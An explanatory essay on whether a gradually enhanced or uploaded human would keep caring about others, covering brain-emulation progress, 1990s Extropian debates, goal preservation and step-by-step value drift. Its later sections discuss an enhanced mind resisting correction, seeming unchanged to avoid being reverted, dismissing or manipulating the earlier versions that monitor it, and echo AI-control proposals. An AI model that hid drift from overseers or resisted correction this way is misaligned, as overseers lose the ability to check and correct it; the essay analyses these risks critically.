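# Would an uploaded or augmented human stay altruistic as intelligence and self-awareness grow?

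## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a person's mind running as software. In the usual picture, technicians scan a brain finely enough to model its parts and their connections, and a computer runs the model. Augmentation covers the other ways of raising a human's mental abilities: drugs, implants, genetic selection or editing, and, for uploads, changes to the software. An enhanced person is an upload or augmented human whose abilities exceed those of ordinary people. Nobody has yet become one in any strong sense, but writers on technology have argued since the 1990s about what such people would do and whether it would be safe to let them hold power.

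Some people would rather see power go to an enhanced human than to any other kind of superior mind. They think a good person who grows smarter and more self-aware in small steps should stay good. This view combines four claims: that the person was good to begin with, that growing abilities don't change how good someone is, that kindness towards neighbours extends to a whole world, and that someone who means well on that scale will also do good. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

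### The routes, and how far along they are

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise. These included computers or networks "waking up", interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge thought that building on human minds was very likely much easier than creating AI from scratch, though so far AI has advanced much faster. He also distinguished a mind that runs faster from one that works differently, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would gain any human insight. An upload could speed up just by moving to better hardware, but someone would have to rewire it for it to think in new ways.

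Brain emulation has got as far as the fruit fly, and even that is incomplete. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which, for the whole brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, cleaning its head and eating. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the brain model was based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Shiu's model takes its wiring from the map and assumes much of the rest. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian publication Троицкий вариант — Наука, every neuron in the model gets the same firing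 threshold and timing because nobody can measure those cell by cell. When experimenters tested the model on living flies, only some of its predictions held. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Patrick Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

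Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They report that no technique yet records nearly every neuron of any animal's brain spike by spike, and that most models still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that mapping a mouse brain could plausibly take five years and cost $100 million, and that a running emulation of a human brain is decades away.

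Brain implants and embryo selection already exist, but neither produces an enhanced person. Surgeons have put implants mainly into people with paralysis or serious neurological illness, to restore lost function. A few companies will score IVF embryos on genes that correlate with intelligence, so that parents can choose among the handful they have. The likely gain is small, and nobody will see it in an adult for about twenty years. Embryo selection also fits poorly with the hope that good people will stay good, which concerns adults whose past behavior is known. It determines which child a couple has, so there is no earlier adult whose kindness anyone could have checked.

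### A doctor and a hundred steps

One hypothetical case is a doctor in her fifties who works at a public hospital. She stays past the end of her shift with patients who have no family, and she gives a tenth of her salary to buy bed nets for children she will never meet. But she loses her temper with administrators, eats meat without thinking much about it, and does more for the patient in front of her than for the ones she reads about.

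A laboratory scans the doctor's brain and starts the upload, which runs at the speed of her old brain and, as far as her friends can tell, behaves exactly like her. The laboratory then enhances her in a hundred steps. The early steps only make her faster. Later ones enlarge her memory and let her hold more ideas in mind at once. Around step fifty she becomes able to observe the processes that produce her moods and motives, and some steps later she can adjust them. By step one hundred she plans, persuades and invents better than anyone alive, and governments have begun to leave decisions to her. She agreed to every step beforehand, and after each one her friends spent a week with her and thought she was still the doctor they knew.

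The friends hope to find her altruistic motivation unchanged. She wants other people to do well for their own sake, not as a means to her own ends. Their welfare is therefore a final value for her, whereas the hospital's funding is an instrumental value, something she wants for what it leads to. Nobody can tell directly from her conduct whether she values their welfare finally or instrumentally, because a colleague who did all the same things to earn a good reputation would look just like her for as long as that reputation was worth having.

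People who would trust her at step one hundred assume that she has an altruistic core, a part of this motivation that survives other changes in her mind and circumstances. Her scope of concern is the set of beings whose welfare matters to her, and how much each one matters. At the start, her patients matter fully, distant children somewhat, and farm animals hardly at all. Self-awareness, which rises steeply around step fifty, means attention to one's own motives, biases and mental workings, and accurate knowledge of them. A person can have the attention without the accuracy, for example by brooding for months over the wrong explanation of a divorce.

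Some changes in her values would not count against her. Suppose she learns at step twenty how much a pig can suffer, and gives up meat. If the doctor at step zero would have accepted this once she understood the reasons, it is an endorsed change. Value drift is a change in final values that the earlier self would not have endorsed, such as a growing conviction that the deaths of very old patients don't matter. An agent that sees drift coming has a reason to resist it, since the change makes things worse by its present values. Philosophers and AI researchers call the tendency to resist drift goal preservation, and much of the case for trusting the doctor depends on it. Moral enhancement means deliberately altering someone's motives or dispositions so that they act better, and engineers could in principle make it one of the hundred steps.

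### Four ways to fail other people

Suppose that at step one hundred she does something terrible to the people who trusted her. Several quite different histories could lead there.

Perhaps she never cared about other people for their own sake. She may have been kind because she needed gratitude and the good opinion of colleagues, and now she needs neither. In that case, her situation has changed but her values have not, so even preserving those values carefully would not have kept her kind.

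Another possibility is that her concern was real and she lost it. At step forty, engineers reduced the distress that used to keep her awake after a bad night. Everybody agreed that she deserved the rest, but the distress was part of what had made her stay with the dying.

Her concern might also stay just as strong but cover different beings. If she came to count ten million uploads, or all animals, or people who will live a thousand years from now, the patients of one present-day city would matter very little by comparison. She would not feel this as a loss. She might think it the best thing the enhancement did for her, and people who shared her new view would agree.

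Finally, she may care about the same people as before but act badly on that concern. For example, she might force a treatment on a city because she is certain it will save lives. She could be mistaken about the treatment, but even if it works, she could be wrong to override the people who refused it.

A patient might not be able to tell these cases apart, but they call for different evidence. A proof that enhanced minds keep their goals would address lost concern, and perhaps changes of scope. It would not address a doctor who had never cared, or a well-meant disaster. Greater intelligence plausibly helps with well-meant mistakes, since a better-informed doctor makes fewer of them, but by step one hundred each mistake affects far more people.

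### Copying a mind and changing it

The scan is meant to copy the doctor, while the hundred steps are meant to change her. Arguments that work for copying her often fail when applied to changing her, and the literature does not consistently separate the two.

Copying raises a question of accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, use "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation need only match the outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would most likely make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. A program trained on the doctor's letters and case notes would sound kind in the same way, but it would be foolish to rely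 on it in a situation that no letter describes, because the program lacks whatever made her kind.

Testers can check a true emulation by comparing the copy with the original, or with what her friends remember of her, and treating any mismatch as an error. This test fails by the hundredth step of enhancement, because everyone expects her to differ from the original and nobody knows beforehand which differences are enhancement and which are damage.

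Copying also takes less understanding. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, likened it to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, expected our ignorance of the brain to keep people from altering themselves much, so they would keep the same sort of motivations. But he thought someone could get around that ignorance by trying crude changes on an upload, equivalent to drugs or even torture, and rerunning the experiment from an identical starting point until something worked. Engineers who took the hundred steps this way could produce a brilliant doctor without knowing what else they had altered.

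Speeding up an upload can change the person as well as copy her, because experience also changes people. At a thousand times normal speed, the doctor lives through a thousand years for every year of her friends' lives. Hanson noted that two copies are identical only at the moment of copying, and that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, an upload might go mad in a way nobody has yet seen.

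### Who goes first?

Hanson's essay appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of radical technological change, and was mostly about economics. He asked what would happen if uploads arrived before human-level AI. He dealt only briefly with whether uploads would feel anything, arguing that a good copy must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. He predicted that once uploads could copy themselves, competition among the copies would decide which human values prevailed. By "values" he meant all preferences, desires and moral convictions, which is a much broader category than final values.

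The magazine's readers overlapped with the Extropians mailing list, where Hal Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had already argued with Vinge over whether humans could understand posthumans at all. On 25 March 1999, Michael Lorrey (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that somebody has to upload first and asked, "Who do you trust?" He wanted candidates to be questioned under lie detectors and to take something like an oath of office. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in the same thread, saw effectively no chance that some humans would come through the change with their selves intact while the others died, because a person whose self survived would not kill fellow humans. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, but at the time he was in a hurry to build one. His remark is an early and very brief version of the claim that goodness survives enhancement.

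A list member who posted as den Otter (1999) trusted no one. He wrote that screening would catch people who lied badly but miss the dangerous ones, and that even the most benevolent person could easily turn into a genocidal "Power", the list's word for a superhuman mind. He proposed that a whole group upload at the same moment, so that nobody got ahead.

About two hours after his remark about surviving selves, Yudkowsky (1999) announced that he wouldn't trust any mind, including his own, unless he could see its source code. He expected that if a large organisation came to control the first uploads, it would pass over den Otter, who openly put himself first, and pick an altruistic list member named Lee Daniel Crocker. In a message that Lorrey (1999) quotes in his reply, Crocker said he was an altruist because he couldn't get what he wanted without other people's cooperation, and that if this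 changed, his attitude probably would too. By his own account, then, his altruism never rested on concern for others. People's theories about their own motives are poor evidence, and Crocker may have been kinder than his theory implied. Still, a selection committee going by reputation would have chosen him. Lorrey proposed choosing people whose sense of who they are depends on keeping their word, and hard-wiring restrictions into the early uploads until perhaps 10,000 of them could hold one another in check.

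By July, den Otter had posed a dilemma, which Yudkowsky (1999) quoted and answered in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*. Either uploaded people keep the key parts of their personalities, in which case the fanatical altruists among them will protect everybody else, or they change beyond recognition, in which case humanity is no worse off than with a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky thought the second outcome much more likely. He objected that upgrading would come after scanning, that human minds tolerate changes of architecture badly, and that den Otter had no way to test the upgrading.

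Neither of them said much about the cases in between. The doctor could keep her memories, her jokes and her loyalty to old friends, lose her concern for strangers, and still be recognisable. Den Otter came close to this when he remarked that he was in some respects the opposite of what he had been at two or five or twelve and still considered himself the same person. His remark is reassuring about identity, but people who have to live under the enhanced person's power need to know whether she will still care about them.

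Later den Otter came to favour a gradual route. In den Otter (1999), *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, hardware takes over from the brain bit by bit until the biological parts are redundant. In den Otter (2000), *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he calls the procedure fancy neurosurgery that surgeons could perfect in simulations and on animals. Animal trials might well show that the copying works, but they would not show what the doctor will want at step eighty.

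Yudkowsky (2000), in the same exchange, agreed that pace matters. Based on his own attempts to analyze his mind using cognitive science, he guessed that a person who gained fine-grained self-awareness slowly would build new motives to replace the old ones, while someone who gained it fast would run a serious risk of insanity. In either case, he did not know what the person would want afterwards. One person's introspection is weak evidence, but it raised the question of how self-knowledge itself affects motives, which the discussion of screening and oaths had left out.

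Two days earlier, den Otter (2000) had argued that altruism is merely a subgoal, a survival strategy for weak creatures who need one another, and that a mind that needs nobody will drop it. Yudkowsky replied that this confuses genes with people. Altruism may have spread because it helped genes spread, but a person who inherits the motive need not hold it for that reason. Selfishness has the same kind of origin, so a mind that discarded altruism as an evolutionary leftover would have as much reason to discard the urge to eliminate rivals.

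Yudkowsky has the stronger logical argument, because something that was instrumental for evolution can be a final value for the doctor. But this doesn't settle whether the value lasts. The previous July, Yudkowsky had put the chance of benevolent superintelligences at 50%. In the same message he called altruism the default state of intelligence. But by altruism he meant doing what is right, not working for the benefit of others, so he had given no reason to expect altruism in the ordinary sense.

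By about 2010 the idea had come back on internet forums as a proposal to prioritize emulation so that uploads would arrive before AI. Supporters argued that humanity already has many fairly stable and sane minds and only needs to speed them up. They thought that if a thousand uploaded engineers, psychologists and philosophers included a few bad ones, the others could restrain them. Some critics answered that power corrupts humans in particular. Others accepted that a faster copy of a decent person might be decent, but doubted that anyone could gradually raise an upload's intelligence without also changing what it wanted.

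## Why might a gradually enhanced person keep caring about others?

People who expect an enhanced person to stay good often treat the point as too obvious to argue for. *Biological superintelligence* (Bouchard, 2023) defines its title term as any superhuman mind whose architecture closely resembles a human brain's, whether it runs on cells or on a computer. The essay claims that such a mind, if it arrived before human-level AI, would solve the alignment problem (how to get a powerful system to want what its makers want) and the control problem (how to keep it in check if it doesn't) "by avoiding them entirely". It gives no reason to think that a person's values would survive the enhancement. Its list of candidates also includes AI that only imitates the general design of a brain, and such a system may have no earlier kindness to preserve.

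For the doctor, the missing argument could go like this:

1. A faithful upload of an altruist starts out with the altruist's motives.
2. Someone who cares about others has a reason to protect that concern from change.
3. If enhancement comes in small steps, she can inspect each change and undo the ones she rejects.
4. As she becomes more self-aware, she can see unwanted changes that an ordinary person would miss.

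A gradually enhanced person will still care about other people after a hundred steps, and any changes in her values will be ones she would have endorsed at the start.

Defenders need all four premises to justify trusting the doctor before anyone has seen how she turns out. If she wants to stay kind but can't tell when she is changing, for example, she is no better able to protect her kindness than the rest of us. The conclusion could still be true if one of the premises is false, since many people stay kind for sixty years without guarding their kindness or examining it closely.

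### The first minute

If the emulation is accurate, the upload wakes with the motives the doctor had when the technicians scanned her. Nothing has happened yet to change them. If something the upload sees in her first minute makes her less kind, it would have made the original doctor less kind too. Anyone who accepts that emulation is possible should find this hard to reject.

The scan also carries over everything else about her. *3. Uploading*, which argues for giving uploads human rights, predicts that a faithful copy will have "all the same desires and drives as a human" and will resent being a slave or a second-class citizen. The copy keeps the doctor's temper with administrators as well as her concern for patients, and it would feel whatever she would feel about a laboratory that owned the computer she ran on.

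In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thinks that minds copied or extended from humans will probably share their sources' basic values. He expects their other values to shift with their circumstances. For example, because people value their own survival, emulations might come to value emulations more highly than biological people do. The doctor could keep all her basic values and still side with the uploads in a dispute over electricity.

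A lot also depends on how much of the body the technicians emulate. A brain without a body has no hunger, tired legs or racing heart. If part of the doctor's sympathy for an exhausted patient comes from knowing exhaustion herself, an accurate model of her brain in a crude virtual body might be less sympathetic from the start. The obvious answer is to simulate the body too, which looks more like an engineering requirement than an objection, though nobody knows how detailed the body would have to be. Well-fed people with secure homes already think little about food and safety, and they don't seem to lose interest in others as a result.

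A sceptic can accept that the doctor would still care about others in the first minute, but ask whether she would in the 999,999th. For her, that minute comes almost two years later. If she runs at a thousand times normal speed, less than seventeen hours will have passed for everyone else. By then, experience alone may have changed her.

To make a person smarter, engineers have to change something in her mind or add something to it. A change may alter whatever made her kind. *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, which discusses using genetic editing to get ahead of AI, concedes that the edits might "change or destroy our values". Our own descendants could then cause a disaster like the one people imagine from a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips.

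If the engineers add something powerful, the doctor is much like a human working with an AI, and somebody has to align the added part. A commenter on Bouchard's essay calls this the "Dr. Octopus" problem, after the Spider-Man villain whose mechanical arms run on an AI that takes control of him.

Some additions are probably harmless. A larger short-term memory, for example, might not change the person's motives. General intelligence is harder to separate from values, because people use many of the same abilities to decide what they want and to work out how to get it. Chalmers notes that even if early minds have values we approve of, those values aren't guaranteed to last all the way to superintelligence.

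### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because taking it would lead to people's deaths, and he cares about that now. The later Gandhi might be delighted with his new life, but the present Gandhi makes the choice, based on his present values.

Writers on AI usually credit the general argument for goal preservation to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose 2007 and 2008 papers Chalmers lists among the fuller treatments of how to constrain an AI's values. Suppose an agent has values V and could either keep them or come to act on different values, W. She has to compare these two futures using V, since those are the values she has. If she is equally capable in both, she will normally bring about more of what V counts as good by aiming at V than by aiming at W, so she keeps V.

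This reasoning applies whether or not V is admirable, so a torturer has just as much reason to refuse a pill that would make him gentle.

The argument also compares two equally capable agents, but enhancement makes the later one more capable. Suppose the doctor expects to save 1,000 more lives as she is. Step sixty would let her save 3,000, but it has a one-in-five chance of making her indifferent to strangers, in which case she would save nobody. The step would save an expected 2,400 lives, so by her present values she should take it. But if she would cause more than 7,000 deaths once indifferent, she should stay as she is.

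So a sincere altruist who reasons well might knowingly take a serious risk of losing her altruism. Chalmers describes an extreme case, in which saving the world requires creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values quite right. The doctor would face milder versions of this choice throughout her enhancement. In the early steps she has too little power to do much harm, so a risk to her values would seem minor.

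If the gamble at step sixty goes wrong and the doctor becomes indifferent, goal preservation starts to work against everybody else. She will refuse a treatment that would restore her old concern, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

All this is about an idealised agent who has clear final values and controls how she changes. Human beings probably don't fit that description.

Discussions of AI often assume that a mind's goals are separate from its reasoning. Chalmers traces this assumption to David Hume, on whose view a mind could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, but says it isn't obvious that human minds have separate goals. If the doctor's concern for others is spread through her habits, her feelings and her way of thinking about people, there may be no separate goal for her to protect while the engineers improve the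 rest.

The doctor may also be mistaken about which of her values are final, meaning held for their own sake. A small child who adores her alphabet blocks would probably refuse a pill that made them boring. Twenty years later she can picture every arrangement of the blocks in her head, and she doesn't miss them. Perhaps she loved what the blocks let her do. Similarly, the doctor could sincerely believe that she values her patients for their own sake and be wrong.

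*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about enhancing people with brain-computer interfaces, is optimistic overall but gives two awkward examples about control. People with clinical depression often say they want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy. They know exactly which change they want to reverse, but not how. The other example is a patient with an electrode deep in her brain who found that pressing a button produced erotic pleasure. She kept pressing it until she was neglecting all her obligations. She had more control over her own brain than almost anyone else alive, but it didn't help her act on her other values.

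Gandhi can easily refuse the pill because he knows what it does and no part of him wants it. But people are rarely told that a change will make them less compassionate. The doctor had good reasons to accept relief from her distress at step forty, and nobody told her that her patients depended on that distress.

### Checking each step and undoing it

Defenders of gradual enhancement hope that small steps will put the doctor in a position closer to Gandhi's. Although she can't know a change's effects in advance, as he can, she can try it, see what it did and reverse it if she dislikes the result.

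Chalmers suggests something similar for AI, a "cautious intelligence explosion". Designers would give each generation of systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people would have time to study one generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He says this is very far from foolproof but thinks it might improve the odds.

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* has sketched a more detailed procedure for uploads, in which the upload adds or replaces small parts one at a time and leaves an earlier version of itself running to examine the new one and reverse the change if necessary. There could be several such monitors, with a very old version passing its judgments to a more recent one. The commenter finds building a new mind from scratch an extremely frightening way to improve oneself, because new versions should mostly keep the structure of old ones. But the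 commenter doubts that any formula will make self-improvement safe, and expects a mind would have to keep thinking about the problem for as long as it kept growing.

The procedure suits software much better than brains. A laboratory can store a complete copy of the uploaded doctor before step forty and restart it later. A surgeon can switch off an implant but can't return the brain to its state before two years of adapting to the device. The claim that she can undo each change is therefore mostly false for biological augmentation, and a cautious person would want far more evidence before each step.

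Even for uploads, somebody has to decide when to reverse a change. If the changed doctor decides, she will judge the change by her changed values and may see nothing to correct. So her earlier version or other people have to decide, and she then has reason to fear them. The commenter acknowledges that reversing a change might mean terminating the version that has it. Suppose the doctor has lived ten years at high speed since the last check. If she were reversed, she would lose those ten years and every friendship and idea that came out of them, so she has a motive to seem unchanged.

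The commenter's remedy is for the doctor to stay honest with whoever evaluates her. That is good advice, but honesty is one of the traits that enhancement might have damaged, so the check works best if she is still trustworthy.

It is also hard to say which version of the doctor is competent to judge. At step zero she knows what she cared about, but she can't follow the plans she will make at step one hundred. At step ninety-nine she can follow most of them, but she has been through ninety-nine of the same changes, and a long series of acceptable changes could still end somewhere unacceptable. The commenter also thinks some version must be able to rewrite the whole arrangement, or it would become a "stupid broken formality". That is probably right, since rules written at step zero will fit step eighty badly, but a version that can rewrite the rules can also dismiss the monitor who was about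 to stop her.

How much a check reveals depends on what the evaluators look at. The doctor's friends spend a week with her after each step, which is long enough to notice if she has lost her sense of humour. But if she has stopped caring about children she will never meet, they might not find out until she has to choose between helping them and getting something else she wants.

### Watching one's own motives

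If outside checks are this limited, the doctor has to rely more on her own view of her mind. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* defends this approach, claiming that "value stability scales with introspection". It argues that people have some access to their own mental workings and can steer them, so an individual can control where her values drift much better than a laboratory can control a future AI. Few people try to do this, and even fewer combine introspection with a good knowledge of neuroscience or evolutionary psychology. An enhanced person would have better theories of her mind and a finer sense of what it was doing, so, according to the essay, she would be better able to keep her values from drifting.

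The essay adds a design rule to protect this ability. The digital part of a brain-computer interface would process information in layers, and every few layers it would convert its results into ordinary brain activity before continuing. The person could then notice the intermediate results much as she notices her own thoughts. Without some such rule, she might receive conclusions or wishes from an implant with no trace of where they came from.

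The claim is further from what the doctor's friends want than it sounds. In the essay, "value stability" means a readiness to carry out a pivotal act, a single decisive intervention, to secure a "long reflection" with as few changes to human culture as possible. A long reflection is a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. A guardian could meet this definition out of duty while being cold, and a gentle doctor would fail it if she refused to impose a decisive act on anybody. So even if introspection produced stability in this sense, the doctor might still have become indifferent to the people she was protecting.

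The essay also offers no data. It concedes that typical people are bad at keeping their values stable when they first gain power, partly because they don't try to be consistent over time and don't understand how reward works in their brains. If so, its claim is about a kind of person nobody has yet observed in power. Yudkowsky's guess that even a slow gain in self-awareness would replace a person's motives is no better supported. Psychologists have tested ordinary self-reflection, and their results are a better guide than either guess.

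The essay's most useful distinction is between changes that disable a person and changes that don't. Most of the bad mental habits that self-modification might lock in would probably be disabling, which would make them less dangerous to others. Someone who spends all day pressing a pleasure button, for example, would be too impaired to conquer anyone. One worrying exception is reduced empathy for people outside one's own group, which doesn't impair a person's work. The essay says it has no tools for patterns that are harder to predict.

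That exception is very close to the case that matters most here. If the doctor stops caring about strangers, she will plan and invent as well as ever, and will probably feel less distress. With perfect self-awareness, she could report that the suffering of strangers troubled her at step forty and no longer does. But because she no longer cares, she has lost her main reason to restore that concern.

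Introspection can protect an enhanced person's concern for others only if she foresees its loss or notices it while she still cares enough to object. The speed of each enhancement therefore matters as much as how well she knows herself. A doctor whose concern fades over a year of subjective time has that year to notice and object, but if it vanishes overnight, she will fully understand the loss the next morning and not want it reversed.

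A promise might help in the second case. The same commenter argues that a candidate should have kept difficult promises, even at a loss to themselves, without expecting a reward, and suspects that many of the successful outcomes would involve a mind that honours its commitments. The doctor could promise at step zero to return to her last stored version if her friends asked her to. If she later stopped caring about strangers but still kept her word, she would go back. Lorrey's plan for choosing the first uploads relied on the same trait. A promise only helps if respect for promises survives enhancement, and nobody knows whether it survives any better than kindness does.

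### What defenders can still say

Defenders of the doctor can keep much of their argument without assuming that she is an idealised agent. Most parents have never worked out their final values and misunderstand many of their own motives, yet nearly all of them would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children, without needing decision theory to see why. People's brains and opinions also change enormously between eighteen and eighty, and many people stay recognisably kind. The doctor would start with an unusually strong concern for others, know that it was at risk, and have friends, records and stored copies to help her keep it. On this view, a strong attachment and some warning might be enough to preserve her concern, even if goal preservation isn't a law of rational agency.

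It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that messy minds can't protect what they care about, but it works less well for concern for strangers. People guard their love for their children far more fiercely than their concern for people they will never meet, and at step one hundred nearly everyone in the doctor's power is a stranger to her. The people who stayed kind until eighty also had roughly ordinary abilities and, for the most part, very little power.

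Defenders can also argue that the doctor only has to be safer than the other minds that might gain the same power. Chalmers thinks a world of human-based minds may carry smaller risks than one of unfamiliar AIs, because we at least understand the flaws in human values well. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* points out that whatever reward system human brains use has already produced kind people. This comparison favours the doctor most at the beginning, when she is still much like the people we know. Each change to her mind makes our experience of other people a poorer guide to her, and by step one hundred she may be unfamiliar too.

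One way to keep the advantage is to stop early. *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes enhancing people for a limited job, solving the alignment problem. It argues that people today are not intelligent enough for their belief that a solution works to be good evidence that it does. Someone a few steps above the best living researchers might judge solutions more reliably, and colleagues could check her work without giving her authority over anyone. If her motives became slightly worse, they would have a fair chance of noticing before she did much damage. That is a reasonable case for taking the doctor to step ten or twenty and giving her a research post, while other people make the decisions.

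## Can many small, acceptable changes add up to different values?

Stopping at step ten or twenty limits how far the doctor can change. Before taking her to step one hundred, we would need to know whether changes that each look harmless are also harmless in combination.

We can learn almost nothing from an upload's first minute about whether small changes will eventually alter her values. Even without enhancement, they might have changed after about two years. The human brain evolved piecemeal and was not designed to keep its values fixed. If her altruism depends on empathy, and something in her new life slowly weakens that empathy, she could fail to protect her values in time even if she starts on the first day.

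Enhancement adds another difficulty because a step can be small by one measure and large by another. Some people who have no worries about the scan expect that if their intelligence doubled overnight, within hours they would hold values that they would now find radically different. They are guessing, but human values and intelligence are hard to separate. The doctor's concern for a child she will never meet depends partly on how vividly she can picture the child and how far ahead she thinks. If step thirty changes either of those, it also changes how much she cares about the child, yet engineers who measured the step by her test scores could honestly call it minor.

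### Gandhi at one percent a time

Gandhi could easily refuse the murder pill because it would have changed him completely. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering him weaker pills, each of which lowers his reluctance to murder by 1% and comes with $1 million. The first pill looks like a good deal, because Gandhi would still be a pacifist with 99% of his original reluctance and could give the money to a charity that saves lives. He might decide to take five pills and stop at 95%, the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals.

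But the man deciding whether to take the sixth pill is no longer the original Gandhi. He has 95% of the original's reluctance to kill, thinks the original was a little self-righteous, and wouldn't mind going down to 90%. If each version accepts a further drop of five points and no more, the pills will eventually lead him to kill people in the streets of Delhi. The original would have been horrified by the last pill, even though every version approved of the next few.

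The doctor's friends are in much the same position. They spend a week with her after each step and conclude that she is still the doctor they know. After a few dozen steps, though, they are mostly comparing her with the doctor they saw last time, not with the original.

In Alexander's other example, which involves no pill, he sits down to a computer game meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, at 12:10 he wants another ten, and he is still playing at sunrise. His deeper wishes needn't have changed during the night, because each time he decided to continue, he gave the most weight to whatever was closest. A doctor with stable final values could overshoot in the same way, by judging each time that one more step would do no harm.

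His remedy is to pick a stopping point in advance and attach a penalty to passing it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The later Gandhi will want a new limit at 90%, so something other than his opinion at that point has to enforce the first one. An obvious stopping point also helps. Midnight works better than 12:10 because a player who ignores midnight has no other natural place to stop. Step thirty-seven is not an obvious place for the doctor to stop, but the step at which she first becomes able to adjust her own motives might be.

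### What the losses add up to

Each of Alexander's pills removes one point of Gandhi's reluctance, so a hundred pills would remove all of it. For the doctor, it may be more realistic to assume that each step removes 1% of her remaining altruistic motivation. After *n* steps she keeps 0.99^*n* of what she started with, which is about 37% after 100 steps. She has then lost almost two thirds of her altruistic motivation, though each step removed only 1% of what was left.

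Checking helps a great deal, even when it is imperfect. If evaluators catch and fully undo nine losses in every ten, about ten of the hundred remain, which leaves her with about 90% (0.99^10). The number that slip through depends partly on luck, but in most runs it would be between four and sixteen, leaving her with 85% to 96%.

The 1% figure is made up. Nobody has measured how much an enhancement reduces altruism, and there is no unit for measuring it. The calculation is useful mainly for showing what a defender or a critic has to assume.

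The fall to 37% assumes that every step pushes the same way. If each step were as likely to add 1% as to remove it, the doctor would finish within about ten percent of where she began roughly two times in three. A fall to 37% therefore requires a consistent downward bias, and a critic should explain what causes it. The relief from distress at step forty suggests one answer, since engineers who want her to be comfortable and effective will tend to remove whatever makes caring painful. That seems plausible, but it is a guess.

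The sum also assumes that missing one loss doesn't make the evaluators more likely to miss the next. Real losses would probably share causes. Suppose the laboratory uses one method throughout, and there is a nine-in-ten chance that the evaluators' test can detect the kind of loss this method produces. If it can, they catch every loss and the doctor keeps all her concern; if it can't, they miss all hundred and she ends at 37%. The average is about 94%, higher than before, but the people she governs have only one doctor, and there is a one-in-ten chance that she has lost most of her concern.

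Her behavior might not decline at the same rate as her motivation, either. She stays with a dying patient as long as her concern outweighs her wish to go home. Her concern could fall for sixty steps without changing what she does, and then at step sixty-one she might start going home every night.

### When the judge changes too

The 90% figure assumes that evaluators are as good at step one hundred as they were at step one, which may not be true of the doctor if she does her own checking. Suppose she looks for losses because she cares about other people, and the share she catches is proportional to how much of that concern remains. She would catch 90% of losses with her concern intact and 45% with half of it gone. The table shows how much of her original motivation she would keep, on average, if the enhancement continued past the hundredth step.

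| Steps | Nobody checks | The judge stays the same | The judge fades with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 85% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 61% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 34% |

With the fading judge, she loses only five points over the first hundred steps, which her friends could easily miss. She loses most of what is left over the next two hundred. A good early record is therefore weaker evidence about later steps than it looks.

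Gandhi's judgment fails in a different and worse way. He stays alert and knows exactly how many pills he has taken, but the standard he applies keeps changing. In the doctor's example, the choice of comparison matters far more than careful measurement. Suppose her evaluators share Gandhi's 5% tolerance and measure perfectly. If they compare each version with the one before, they see a 1% loss every time, approve it, and end up with a doctor at 37%. If they compare each version with the doctor at step zero, they approve step five, which leaves her at 95.1%, and reject step six, which would leave her at 94.1%.

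That is a strong reason to keep the original doctor as the standard. But doing so stops the enhancement at step five unless the engineers find a way to take the sixth step without any loss.

### Keeping the first doctor as judge

A stored copy of the doctor doesn't drift, but it can start to drift once somebody runs it to ask for a verdict.

In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines a man who wants to be more altruistic and improves himself in stages. The man comes to care equally about all sentient creatures, then about all living things, and ends up valuing everything, apparently including rocks. Armstrong meant this as a problem for plans to work out what people would want if they became better by their own standards. Most people who replied found the ending absurd but disagreed about where the story went wrong. One blamed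 the first step because "more altruism" doesn't specify a particular direction. Another blamed the last because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

Several readers wanted the first version of the man to act as judge. One suggested that he should hear the second version's case and approve it before anything else happened, and that nobody should ever delete him. Another proposed that the first and seventh versions debate the change, which would stand if the first was convinced. But the seventh might be clever enough to convince him by something close to hypnosis, and might consider that a decent way to talk to slower minds. The proposer then ruled out any method that the listener would regard as manipulation if he knew all the facts. Another reader pointed out that deciding which facts are morally relevant is a large part of the problem the debate was supposed to solve.

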